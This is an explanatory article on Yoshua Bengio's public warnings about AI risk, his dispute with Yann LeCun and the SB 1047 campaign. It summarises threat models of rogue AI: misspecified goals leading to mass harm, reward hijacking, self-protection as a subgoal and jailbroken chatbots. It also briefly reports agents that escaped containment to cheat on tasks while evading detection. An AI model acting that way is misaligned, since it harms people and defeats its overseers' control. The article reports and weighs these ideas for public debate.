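# Yoshua Bengio's public advocacy on X, 2023 to 2025

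## Bengio's turn to AI risk and his essays of 2023

Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that underlies most of today's AI. Since 2023 he has warned publicly that advanced AI could cause mass death, a lasting loss of human control or human extinction. He has spread that warning partly through his account on X (called Twitter until July 2023). Through the end of 2025 he used the account to promote his essays, the California AI safety bill SB 1047, the International AI Safety Report (a government-backed review of the science, which he chairs) and LawZero, the research nonprofit he launched in June 2025. He set out most of his reasoning in longer documents, beginning with three essays he posted on his blog between May and August 2023.

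Few AI researchers have more standing than Bengio. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, and journalists have since called the three the "godfathers" of AI. His work on attention, which lets a network weigh the importance of different parts of its input, led to the Transformer, the design behind large language models such as ChatGPT. He founded Mila, Quebec's AI institute. He also sits on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, according to *AI Researcher Yoshua Bengio Becomes First Living Scientist to Reach 1 Million*, a Mila press release about his Google Scholar citations.

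### What changed his mind

*Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio's essay of August 2023, is the fullest account of the change. In it he describes a career that began in 1986 and for most of that time had nothing to do with danger. He had read a preprint of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of machines whose objectives do not match human intentions. He understood the argument but carried on as before, because human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away and the systems in his lab were too incompetent to feel like a threat.

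When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured, because the system had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then showed progress at slow, deliberate reasoning, the ability he had thought was missing. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had achieved this with more computing power and training, without any new principle. He had also spent over two years on a method that might close the same gap in reasoning. He therefore cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, "with 90% confidence".

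He does not derive that range from anything, and his statements of it vary slightly. Seven weeks earlier, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio had called the same 5 to 20 years a 95% interval and put his old horizon at 20 to 100 years. These are round numbers that express his beliefs. There is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size. In July 2023 Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told a US Senate subcommittee that he, Hinton and LeCun had all revised their estimates of when human-level AI would arrive. If he was right about LeCun, who rejects his conclusions about the danger, the two agreed that timelines had shortened but disagreed about what that meant.

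Other accounts emphasize different causes. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, based on an interview in late August 2023, describes his reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral", which does not fit very well with the account of him testing the chatbot for bugs, though in both he adjusts slowly through the winter and spring. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said that he had already known the safety arguments but took them seriously only once he thought about his children and his grandchild, who might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. He said that "love, not fear" made him pivot. A critic could quote that as an admission that feeling changed his mind. Bengio would probably agree in part, since in his August essay he also blames feeling for the years in which he looked away.

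Bengio went public with two open statements. In March 2023 he signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in developing AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Fortune listed him as its first signatory, ahead of Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. At the end of May he signed a much shorter statement, alongside Hinton and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, which ranked "the risk of extinction from A.I." with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Unlike the letter, the May statement made no concrete demand, which may be part of why the head of a leading AI company could sign it.

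### The account on X

Much less is certain about the account itself, @Yoshua_Bengio. Bengio, in *Yoshua Bengio’s blog*, gave the short life of social media posts as his reason for starting to blog at all: what he wrote there tended "to be only temporarily visible", and he wanted somewhere permanent. (The rest of that first post is mostly about climate change, then one of his main worries, and about getting machine learning researchers to fly less.)

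Only a scattered part of what Bengio wrote on X is publicly retrievable, mainly where other people quoted or copied it. The available posts do not show when he opened the account or how he described himself there in 2023, and the record is too incomplete to count how many of his posts linked to longer texts.

Bengio may have used X in the same way as Bluesky, a rival short-message network where he also posts, though his Bluesky posts are not enough to establish this. In October 2025 Bengio (2025) used Bluesky to link to a public statement on superintelligence and to a TIME article about companies' private AI development that he had written with the AI governance researcher Charlotte Stix, adding only a few sentences of his own. But he also introduced an update to the International AI Safety Report there in a ten-part thread, so he sometimes explained the material in the posts themselves.

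### How Rogue AIs may Arise

On 22 May, Bengio (2023) published *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, an essay structured like a proof, with numbered definitions, hypotheses and claims. It first defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large share of humanity, even endangering the species or the biosphere. Because the definition concerns what a system could do, a system can meet it without ever hurting anyone.

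Hypothesis 1 is that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine because brains are biological machines. Bengio writes that rejecting it requires either believing in some supernatural ingredient or giving up computational functionalism, the view that intelligence consists of causal relationships and computations that do not depend on the particular hardware. Hypothesis 2 is that a computer able to learn as well as a human would generally end up smarter than humans. It could read the whole internet, copy itself onto many machines and pool what the copies learn. By comparison, spoken language carries about 39 bits per second, a figure Bengio cites in the August essay. He allows that evolution gave brains some learning tricks that current AI lacks, and notes that a brain runs on about 12 watts and a large training cluster on about a million watts.

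He then adds one more definition, of an autonomous goal-directed entity, which sets and pursues goals of its own, possibly as steps toward a goal that people gave it. From there the claims follow quickly:

1. Someone could build a superintelligent AI that is autonomous and goal-directed, since researchers already train goal-directed systems by reinforcement learning, that is, by rewarding success.
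2. Such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere. Asked to fix climate change, it might design a virus that kills most people, because people are the main obstacle and nobody had made clear enough what counts as harm.
3. Someone could therefore build a potentially rogue AI as soon as the principles of superintelligence are known.

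Hypothesis 1 concerns what is possible in principle, but when Bengio moves on to hypothesis 2, he restates it as "we understand principles that can give rise to human-level learning abilities", a much bigger claim that nobody could have established in 2023. He restores the condition in claim 3 ("as soon as"), so the conclusion still holds, but it gives no timeline. Claim 2 is close to true by definition, as he more or less admits. The argument establishes only a possibility, and Bengio imagines two objections on that point, that harm need not follow and that a rogue AI need not be built. He answers the first by saying that nobody yet knows how to align such a system with human values, and that a gap in power between AI and people would magnify a slight misalignment. He answers the second by describing ways it might happen.

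In the simplest scenario, someone creates a rogue AI on purpose. Angry, hateful or psychotic people exist, and a public recipe for a rogue AI would give them the means they now lack. Unlike a nuclear bomb, which takes huge capital and wrecks one city or region, the recipe might need only software and ever cheaper hardware. As evidence that safeguards would not hold, Bengio cites users who "jailbroke" ChatGPT within months, using prompts to get around the restrictions OpenAI had trained into it. He thinks this scenario alone justifies massive investment in research and policy.

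People who don't want a catastrophe could also cause one. An AI agent, a system that plans and acts to reach a goal, has to choose subgoals that its designers may not foresee. A military AI told to destroy an enemy's computer infrastructure might first seek more data and experience, and treat the enemy's people as an obstacle. Armies and companies still have reason to build such agents, because more autonomy can make a system stronger.

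Wireheading is a special case, named after an experiment in which an animal can press a lever to send current through a wire into its brain's pleasure centre and keeps pressing until it starves. An AI that seized control of its own reward signal might likewise put keeping the reward coming ahead of everything else, including any rules against harming people. Bengio's better illustration is the corporation. Society wants useful goods and services but cannot write that down as an instruction, so it settles for "maximize profit while respecting laws". Some firms then find loopholes. They pollute when paying the fine is cheaper, and they lobby to change the laws that define their objective. Bengio then asks readers to imagine a smarter corporation with no humans in it. The comparison is good evidence that optimizing a proxy goes wrong in ordinary life. It is weaker evidence of how much harm an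 AI could do, because corporations have done this for centuries without ending civilization, and Bengio concedes that the severity of the harm is unknown.

Bengio describes two further pressures in the same direction. Some researchers are drawn to building humanlike machines, and might give them something like a survival instinct. Competition among developers also works like natural selection, because thousands of people vary the designs and everyone copies the most powerful ones, which will tend to be more autonomous. In 2023 he had only thought experiments and analogies for the unintended route. By September 2026, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he could cite real incidents in which AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks while trying to avoid detection.

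Bengio's proposed remedies range from the specific to the utopian. He proposes banning AI systems more capable than GPT-4 from having autonomy and agency. He also proposes an international treaty, which rivals would sign for the same reason the US and the USSR signed nuclear treaties. To reduce the number of would-be mass murderers, he wants less inequality, worldwide mental health care and an end to war. He rejects a world government that watches every citizen, because such a regime would put its own power first. The ban follows most directly from his argument, since every route he describes requires a system that acts. The safest AI he can imagine has no agency, only a scientific understanding of the world. He later developed this idea under the name Scientist AI.

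People already working on AI risk soon read Bengio's essay. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that had organized the extinction statement, condensed the essay to "Four steps to rogue AI" in its *AI Safety Newsletter #8*.

### The FAQ and its formula

Bengio published the FAQ a month later, on 24 June according to the blog feed that RSS Parrot relays. He said he wrote it partly because he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". In it, a concerned person answers a sceptic's questions. The FAQ also widens the meaning of catastrophe to include severe damage to democracy and human rights.

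Before the dialogue he sets a poll. Instead of asking experts outright how likely doom is, Bengio asks for four probabilities, each on the assumption that society and its regulations do not change in any relevant way:

- P_A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- P_B: given A, someone will intentionally give such an AI an aim whose achievement would be catastrophic.
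- P_C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- P_D: given A and either B or C, existing defences will protect us.

The risk is then approximately

P_A × (1 − (1 − P_B) × (1 − P_C)) × (1 − P_D).

The middle factor is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. Bengio does not assign values to these probabilities. If, for illustration, P_A = 0.5, P_B = 0.2, P_C = 0.5 and P_D = 0.5, the middle factor is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the risk is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15, or 15%.

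Experts will disagree about all four values, so Bengio says to average the product over their answers. Suppose, again as an illustration, that defences are sure to fail (P_D = 0) and that each expert gives one number for A and one for "B or C". One expert says 0.8 and 0.8, the other 0.1 and 0.1. Their products are 0.64 and 0.01, which average 0.325. Averaging the answers first and then multiplying gives 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20, because it leaves out the fact that the same person is worried about both things. This second method can also give too high a result. If one expert said 0.8 and 0.1 and the other 0.1 and 0.8, each product would be 0.08, but the second method would still give about 0.20. Bengio's procedure is the right one, and it lets a worried minority raise the result considerably.

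He adds in passing that cutting the number of people with access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability by almost as much. This holds only if misuse is not already close to certain. If each user independently has a one-in-a-million chance of giving the fatal instruction, cutting the number of users from a million to a thousand lowers the chance that somebody gives it from about 63% to about 0.1%. But if each user's chance is one in ten thousand, the same cut lowers the overall chance from near certainty to about 10%, which is only a tenfold reduction.

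The formula also covers only superhuman AI, which Bengio defines as outperforming people on a vast array of tasks, though he argues further down that a system good at language and manipulation could do enormous harm without being better than people at everything. It estimates the risk if nobody acts, so it is more a reason to act than a forecast.

Some of the dialogue repeats the May essay, and the new exchanges are mostly about timing and defence. One objection is that nobody could have written aircraft safety rules before the Wright brothers. Bengio answers that a technology with over 100 million users is well past that stage, and that licensing, audits and reporting do not depend on knowing a machine's exact form. Another objection is that an AI able to understand human values would pose no alignment problem. He replies that understanding what people want is different from doing it.

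The hardest question Bengio raises is whether a large number of safe AIs would protect us from the occasional rogue one. He grants that they would help if they were safe and of comparable intelligence. But he worries that a sudden algorithmic advance could put one system far ahead of all the others, leaving its handlers with "something like dynamite in their hands". The case for relying on safe AIs is therefore strong if progress is slow and widely shared, and he says that society would then have a chance to adapt. He would prefer to place the most powerful systems with international organizations that serve no single company or country.

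### Why researchers resist

Bengio opened the third essay, on 12 August, by disputing a BBC headline from 31 May that said he felt "lost" over his life's work. He wrote that this was "a statement I never made", to the BBC or anyone else. By his account, he had said that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built a career and an identity around doing something useful.

The BBC's *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work* only partly supports Bengio's correction. It includes the remark about emotional difficulty, but immediately afterwards quotes him as saying, "You could say I feel lost." Fortune repeated the line the same day but took it from the BBC, so it does not independently confirm the quotation. Bengio may have been conceding an interviewer's word. The phrase "over life's work" is the BBC's own, and nothing in the quotation ties the feeling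 to regret about his research; he went straight on to say that one has to keep going. He had fair grounds to object to the headline, but according to the article he did use the word "lost".

More broadly, he asked why rational colleagues who share the same values disagree so sharply about AI risk. He thinks part of the reason is that it is painful to accept that AI could be destructive. Researchers want to believe their work does good, so someone who has spent decades on AI has a motive to dismiss that possibility or reach for a comforting argument. He says this was true of him before 2023.

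This explanation of other people's views has an obvious weakness, because a motive for believing something does not make it false. A sceptic could as easily say that scientists find alarm flattering because it makes their work seem momentous. Bengio recognises at least some of this. He tells people on both sides, himself included, to look for confirmation bias and self-serving bias in their own certainty, and he objects equally to predictions of certain doom and to dismissing the risk as science fiction. He draws a comparison with machine learning, where models that fit the same data well can give very different predictions for cases the data do not cover. The sensible response, he says, is to weigh all the views consistent with the facts instead of committing to one. He also calls social media "terribly polarizing" while mentioning the arguments he was having in public and in person.

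Bengio believes uncertainty about AI risk does not justify waiting to act, and he illustrates this with a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10% and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility. Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume it would happen and take precautions. Bengio wants scientists to be as cautious as Fermi in their claims while still taking precautions, as Szilard advised.

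## The argument with Yann LeCun, 2023 and 2024

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, was the most prominent colleague Bengio failed to persuade. They were old friends who had worked together at Bell Labs and set up a Canadian research programme in 2014. During 2023 and 2024 they argued about AI risk on stage in Toronto, under a Facebook post and in the press. LeCun also argued at length on X, where the surviving replies to him are from people other than Bengio.

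### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Toronto series whose audience votes before and after each debate, debated the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio spoke for it with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had helped lead the call for a six-month pause. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it. A week earlier, in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, Taylor (2023) had reported LeCun's view that an existential threat was "preposterously ridiculous".

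The Canadian news site The Hub published interviews that its executive director, Rudyard Griffiths, recorded with all four speakers shortly before the debate. LeCun told him that AI safety was "just another engineering problem". He said that nobody could explain how to make human-level AI safe because its design had not been invented yet. "It's like asking for turbojets to be safe in 1930," he said. He expected engineers to start with systems well below human intelligence, test them in isolation and improve them step by step. He thought they would stop if they could not make the systems safe, as earlier engineers had given up on nuclear-powered cars. He also did not see why a smart machine would want power, and said that evolution had given a drive to dominate to baboons but not to orangutans.

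Bengio argued mainly about access to powerful AI, repeating his May essay's warning about people who would misuse or misinstruct it. He also answered LeCun's orangutan example by arguing that an agent has to survive to achieve almost any goal, so an AI could come to protect itself, and then to control its surroundings, without inheriting a desire for power. LeCun's point about evolution is an objection to the view that intelligence brings a will to dominate, but Bengio's argument did not depend on that view.

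LeCun's confidence depended partly on a forecast about autoregressive large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, which produce text one small piece at a time. He called them "intrinsically unsafe", so anyone who thought that scaling them up would lead to human-level intelligence should expect the result to be unsafe too. LeCun did not think scaling would achieve this, and he bet that such models would disappear within five years in favour of ones that people could control better.

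Mitchell disagreed with her partner almost as much as with her opponents, because she did not expect AI to become very capable or autonomous any time soon. She disputed a widely reported story that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. She said a person had suggested using the worker and had typed in every step. Tegmark argued that people could lose control of everything even without malice or malfunction, because companies, armies and governments that hand their decisions to AI would outcompete those that don't. In *Munk AI debate*, Steven Byrnes, who sided with Bengio, listed five ways in which the two teams had talked past each other.

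Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the resolution and 33% opposed it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a three-point swing against it, which made LeCun and Mitchell the winners even though about 64% still disagreed with them. A final figure of 61% also circulated. The voting system apparently failed in the hall and the organizers collected the second vote by email, so a difference in who replied could easily account for three points. Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but the net swing would have been the same if 10% had moved against the resolution and 7% toward it.

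### The Facebook comments of October 2023

In October LeCun used a Facebook post to urge the "silent majority" of AI scientists and engineers who believed in AI's power and reliability to speak up. He made the same appeal on X. Bengio replied on Facebook, and the discussion grew to more than 150 comments, according to the technology news site VentureBeat, which mostly paraphrased the comments. The Peak's *The godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is* also places the exchange in the comments on the Facebook post.

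Much of the argument concerned open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. LeCun and most of the press call them "open source". Bengio questioned whether it was wise to release powerful systems this way and compared it to handing out dangerous weapons. Jason Eisner, a Johns Hopkins professor who also directed research at Microsoft Semantic Machines, supported the comparison. Bengio added that restricting access could reduce the harm but not eliminate it.

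LeCun replied that people design AI to enhance human intelligence, not to cause harm. That is true, but people can still use a tool for harm its designers didn't intend. Bengio's comparison of AI to a weapon is also flawed because it leaves out the benefits that a government would have to weigh against the harm. Language models have far more peaceful uses than weapons do.

LeCun (2023) had made a fuller case for openness a month earlier, in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*. He told a US Senate committee that open models let outside researchers find and fix vulnerabilities, and give small firms and universities tools they could never afford to build. The internet already runs on open software such as Linux. Meta, his employer, had released its Llama models openly, so he was defending its strategy as well as his own convictions. But he also told the senators that not every model "can or should be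 open sourced", a concession that rarely came up in the later quarrel.

Bengio also wanted major investment in safety and governance, but LeCun said that a great deal was already going into making AI safe and reliable. They may have had different kinds of work in mind. Stopping a chatbot from giving bad medical advice makes it more reliable, but may do little to control a system smarter than its makers, which was what worried Bengio.

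LeCun said that researchers should build AI to be safe instead of imagining catastrophes, while Bengio said that nobody yet knew how to build a powerful AI that was safe. They were closer on the facts than they sounded, since LeCun had told Griffiths in June that he had a potential solution but had not built it and did not know whether it worked. They disagreed about whether an untested idea was a good enough reason for calm. LeCun was counting on repeated trial and correction, which works for turbojets because a crash does not end aviation, and would work for AI if the early failures were small.

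### The quarrel on X

The argument on X began on 29 October, days before the British government's AI Safety Summit. In posts reproduced by DailyAI, Tegmark asked LeCun for "arguments rather than acronyms". LeCun answered that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, were lobbying for rules that would shut out competitors. He said Tegmark, "Geoff, and Yoshua" were giving the three executives ammunition.

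Two days later LeCun made the same complaint to Geoffrey Hinton, telling him on X that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to put AI research "under lock and key" and protect their business by banning open models. He predicted bad outcomes in the medium term. Hinton mocked the case for openness the same day: "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer." On 1 November LeCun said he was content for governments to regulate products, especially life-critical ones such as driving assistance, but opposed regulating research and development, particularly through limits on computing power. In 2024 he raised a similar objection to California's SB 1047.

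Andrew Ng, a cofounder of Google Brain, had joined the argument from outside X. In June, in a newsletter letter titled *Existential Risk?*, he had asked for a conversation about "realistic risks". Now he told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were stoking fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open models. In his newsletter of 31 October, which VentureBeat quoted, he wrote that his greatest fear was that "overhyped risks (such as human extinction)" would help lobbyists get stifling regulations passed. In *Exaggerated fear of AI is causing real harm*, he extended the charge of stoking fear to nonprofits that raise money to fight "phantoms" and legislators who want campaign contributions. He also described high school students who were reluctant to go into AI because they had heard it might kill everyone.

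Ng and LeCun had a reasonable point about incentives, since a large firm can afford compliance costs that would ruin a small one. But the point doesn't apply well to Hinton and Bengio. Hinton replied on X that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, and he called this a data point that did not fit the conspiracy theory. Bengio was a university professor. LeCun was more careful than Ng here. He said that he had not used the word "lying" and that some of the tech leaders were genuinely worried, though wrong, and suffering from "an unwarranted superiority complex".

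There is no known reply by Bengio on X, but few of his posts there are still public, so he may have written one. His known direct answer came in an interview on 2 November. In Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023), he responded to the claim that AI was not a problem by saying that LeCun "doesn't know — nobody knows", and he called it dangerous to make such claims without strong evidence. He also accepted part of LeCun's complaint, naming concentration of power as "the number two problem" after existential risk and urging governments to listen to people outside the tech companies.

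Two of his other contributions that month came out before LeCun's post to Hinton, so neither was a reply to it. One was an article in Canada's Globe and Mail, in which he wrote that the risks kept him up at night, especially when he thought of his grandson. The other was a paper on managing AI risks that he, Hinton and 22 other academics and experts had published the week before. VentureBeat reported their central demand, that companies and governments devote one-third of their AI research and development budgets to safety. This put a figure on spending, which the Facebook exchange had not done, and gave LeCun's side a specific proposal to reject.

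LeCun and Bengio remained friends. LeCun posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio at Hinton's retirement party, and in the caption he reminded readers that people can disagree about important things "but still be good friends".

### Bengio's full reply

Bengio published his most complete answer, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, on his blog in July 2024. He mentions his many debates with "my friend Yann LeCun" and then responds to 13 objections. He argues that with stakes this high, anyone who concludes that there is nothing to worry about needs very strong evidence, and he says that most of the arguments he has heard are intuitions.

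Bengio's reply on safe design is more precise than anything reported from the Facebook comments. Suppose developers give an AI a main goal G and a safety specification S, presumably written in ordinary language. If the AI can easily achieve G while respecting every reasonable reading of S, there is no problem. If it can't, it will look for a loophole in S, like the corporations in his May 2023 essay, and a more capable AI is more likely to find one. This is a serious problem for LeCun's hope of controlling AI with built-in guardrails, because whoever writes the guardrails may leave loopholes in them. LeCun could answer that developers will find most loopholes while their systems are still weak. Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to patch the rules once they faced a superintelligent AI.

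### Is AGI far off?

Bengio tells people who expect AGI to take many decades that nobody can rule out reaching it sooner by adding "some trick" to current methods. He also argues that laws and treaties take years or decades, so a society that waits for proof will start too late. In 2024 he agreed that chatbots reasoned and planned less well than people. But AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, already planned better than people within a game whose rules its programmers had supplied. He thought the missing breakthrough would combine that kind of planning with GPT-4's knowledge and command of language.

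By Bengio's account, LeCun accepted that human-level AI could arrive within a few years to a few decades, so his case never depended on its being far off. His better argument is that human-level AI will be a different kind of machine from today's language models. He argues that language models learn mostly from text and lack a working understanding of the physical world, so rules aimed at them would hold back useful research and would not cover the system that eventually reaches human level. He told the Senate in 2023 that no robot could match a child at clearing the dinner table and filling the dishwasher.

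AI progress since then has supported Bengio's position. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to work through a problem before answering, which is close to the combination he described. By late 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Mitchell was right that a human had guided GPT-4 in the CAPTCHA story, but the leading systems no longer need someone to type in every step. LeCun's five-year bet runs until June 2028 and is going badly so far, because the strongest models are still based on the ones he expected people to abandon.

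LeCun has left Meta, and the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Yann LeCun* lists him as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. He has not changed his mind. NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026) summarizes a January 2026 New York Times interview in which he argued that the industry's emphasis on language models was leading to a dead end. AI's limited physical skill is probably his best remaining evidence. But Bengio's definition of AGI leaves out tasks that require physical action, and the danger he describes doesn't depend on them. He argues that an AI that matched the best human AI researchers would be enough, because its owner could run hundreds of thousands of copies at once and use them to build a smarter AI.

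### Is open release the safer course?

Bengio conceded more about open release than his weapons comparison suggested. In July 2024 he thought it might well be doing more good than harm, since it let academics study safety and the models were apparently too weak to cause a catastrophe. He objected to letting company executives decide when the harm would outweigh the good, and wanted democratic governments to decide instead.

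LeCun argued that good people are more numerous and better funded than bad ones, so their AI would win. Bengio answered that greater numbers and funding don't help much if the attacker has the advantage. A rogue AI could prepare a pathogen in secret and release it all at once, leaving the defenders to look for a cure while people died. Human armies mostly avoid such weapons because a disease can infect whoever releases it, but that risk wouldn't deter an AI.

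His other argument, which is harder to answer, is that the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies people have downloaded, and those people can retrain them to remove the safeguards. Users can jailbreak a closed model too, but its owner can fix the weakness once someone finds it. The comparison with Linux fails here because Linux users want security updates, whereas a would-be attacker would keep using the unpatched model.

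The critics' best response has two parts. First, LeCun argued on X that a language model might save a would-be bioweapon maker a little time over a search engine, but could not supply the laboratory skill. That claim is about particular models and gets weaker as models improve. The second argument, which holds up longer, is that if only a few companies may hold the most capable systems, they gain enormous power over everyone else. LeCun called that outcome a catastrophe in its own right. Bengio shares the worry, but replies that very few organizations can afford to train the most advanced models anyway. He proposes putting outside stakeholders on their boards and giving trusted researchers controlled access to the code. Companies can already release models, but these measures would have to be in place and working before they could address LeCun's concern.

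Bengio and LeCun therefore both accept that only some models should be open. They disagree about which ones and who should decide, which is a narrower dispute than their posts and comments suggested.

### Is it a Pascal's wager?

Critics say that warnings about extinction work like Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century philosopher, argued that people should act as if God exists, because the loss from wrongly disbelieving would be infinite. People usually measure a risk by multiplying its probability by the size of the loss. If the loss is infinite, the product is infinite too, so even the tiniest chance of hell outweighs everything else.

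Bengio rejects the comparison with Pascal's wager. He argues that the losses need not be infinite, since many finite disasters would be bad enough, and that the probability is not tiny. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm, and writes that "Probabilities of 5% are not Pascal's wager territory." He is right about the arithmetic, since a 5% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives. At the Munk Debate, however, LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity. If he meant, say, one chance in 100 million, the expected loss would be 80 lives.

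The dispute therefore depends on the probability, and a critic can fairly ask where the 5% comes from. Unlike astronomers, who can count asteroids and craters, researchers answering a survey have no past extinctions by AI to count. Someone who thinks the idea far-fetched may still write down 1% or 5%, because few people think naturally in millionths. Bengio concedes that the figure is subjective. He trusts it "to some extent", much as one might trust economists' long-term forecasts, and says that it should not be the only basis for policy. He puts more weight on the reasoning behind the warnings.

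Philosophers have a second objection to Pascal's wager, which is that a different god might punish the people who took it. The objection also applies to AI, because restricting AI could cause a disaster of its own, such as the concentration of power that LeCun feared, or delay medicines that would have saved millions. Bengio agrees that a rational decision has to count the harms on both sides, and he would accept finding the cure for cancer "a bit later" in exchange for safety. He does not estimate how long the delay would be or how many people would die during it.

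## The campaign for California's SB 1047, 2024

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The bill would have put part of what Bengio advocated into law by requiring developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophe. Bengio campaigned for it in a joint letter, a Fortune article and interviews, while LeCun and Andrew Ng campaigned against it. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

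### What the final bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", those whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. Fine-tuning a covered model, meaning training it further on new data, created a new covered model if this used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the two computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation.

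Suppose that computing costs 50 cents per 10^18 operations. A company that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations spends $150 million, so the bill covers the model. (At 30 cents, the same training would cost $90 million and the bill would not apply.) If a startup downloads the model and fine-tunes it with 10^22 operations, it spends $5,000. This is far below both thresholds, so the startup has none of a developer's duties. A firm that fine-tuned the same model with 4 × 10^25 operations would spend $20 million and would itself have to comply.

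The bill is less clear about who would have been responsible for the startup's version. It required the original developer to test for ways others might modify its model, so the drafters evidently wanted the developer to consider cheap modifications. But read literally, the bill's definition of a "covered model derivative" includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which excludes the $5,000 version. This looks like a drafting mistake. A prosecutor could still have argued that the original model had "materially enabled" any harm the startup's version did.

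Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol. This plan had to set out how the company would test for an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" and when it would order a shutdown. Critical harm meant one of the following, or something comparably grave:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
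- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure
- harm on that same scale from an AI that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

If the risk stayed unreasonable, the company could not release the model. It also had to publish a redacted version of the plan, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

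Developers could not silence or punish employees who told the authorities that the company was breaking these rules, or that any AI model, covered or not, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Contractors had the same protection, as did unpaid advisers who worked on such risks.

The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For the $150 million model, the maximum would be $15 million for the first violation and $45 million for a later one. A court could also award damages and issue orders. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, it would consider the quality of the developer's plan, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how both compared with what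 rivals did.

### The letter of 7 August

In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology". The other two signatories were Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who founded Creative Commons, and Stuart Russell. They addressed the letter to Newsom and the leaders of both houses after the Senate had passed an earlier version of the bill but before the Assembly voted.

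Much of the four professors' case concerned requirements that the bill left out. Companies would not need a licence or a government agency's permission to train or release a model. They would assess their own risks, and they would not be strictly liable for a catastrophe (liable even if they had been careful). The professors said that AI systems capable of catastrophe faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops. In response to the threat that companies would leave California, they pointed out that the bill applied to any company doing business there, wherever it was based.

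They also argued, less convincingly, that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. But a company pays for audits, tests and lawyers whether or not the danger is real, so a sceptic had good reason to mind.

The bill they were defending soon became milder. TIME, which had exclusive access to the letter, described a requirement that developers give "reasonable assurances" of safety, whereas the final text required reasonable care. No existing model met the bill's thresholds at that point, as Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation had told the magazine in June. Supporters could cite this as proof that the bill regulated lightly, but it also meant that both sides were arguing about models that did not yet exist.

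### Fei-Fei Li's objections and Bengio's answer

The day before the letter came out, Fortune published *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024), by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whom journalists call the "godmother of AI". Li argued that the bill would damage universities, small companies and open-source software without fixing the problems it was meant to solve. Bengio replied in the same magazine on 15 August. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had set up a website against the bill, had invested in Li's startup. A note under Bengio's reply disclosed that Wiener's office had facilitated the article.

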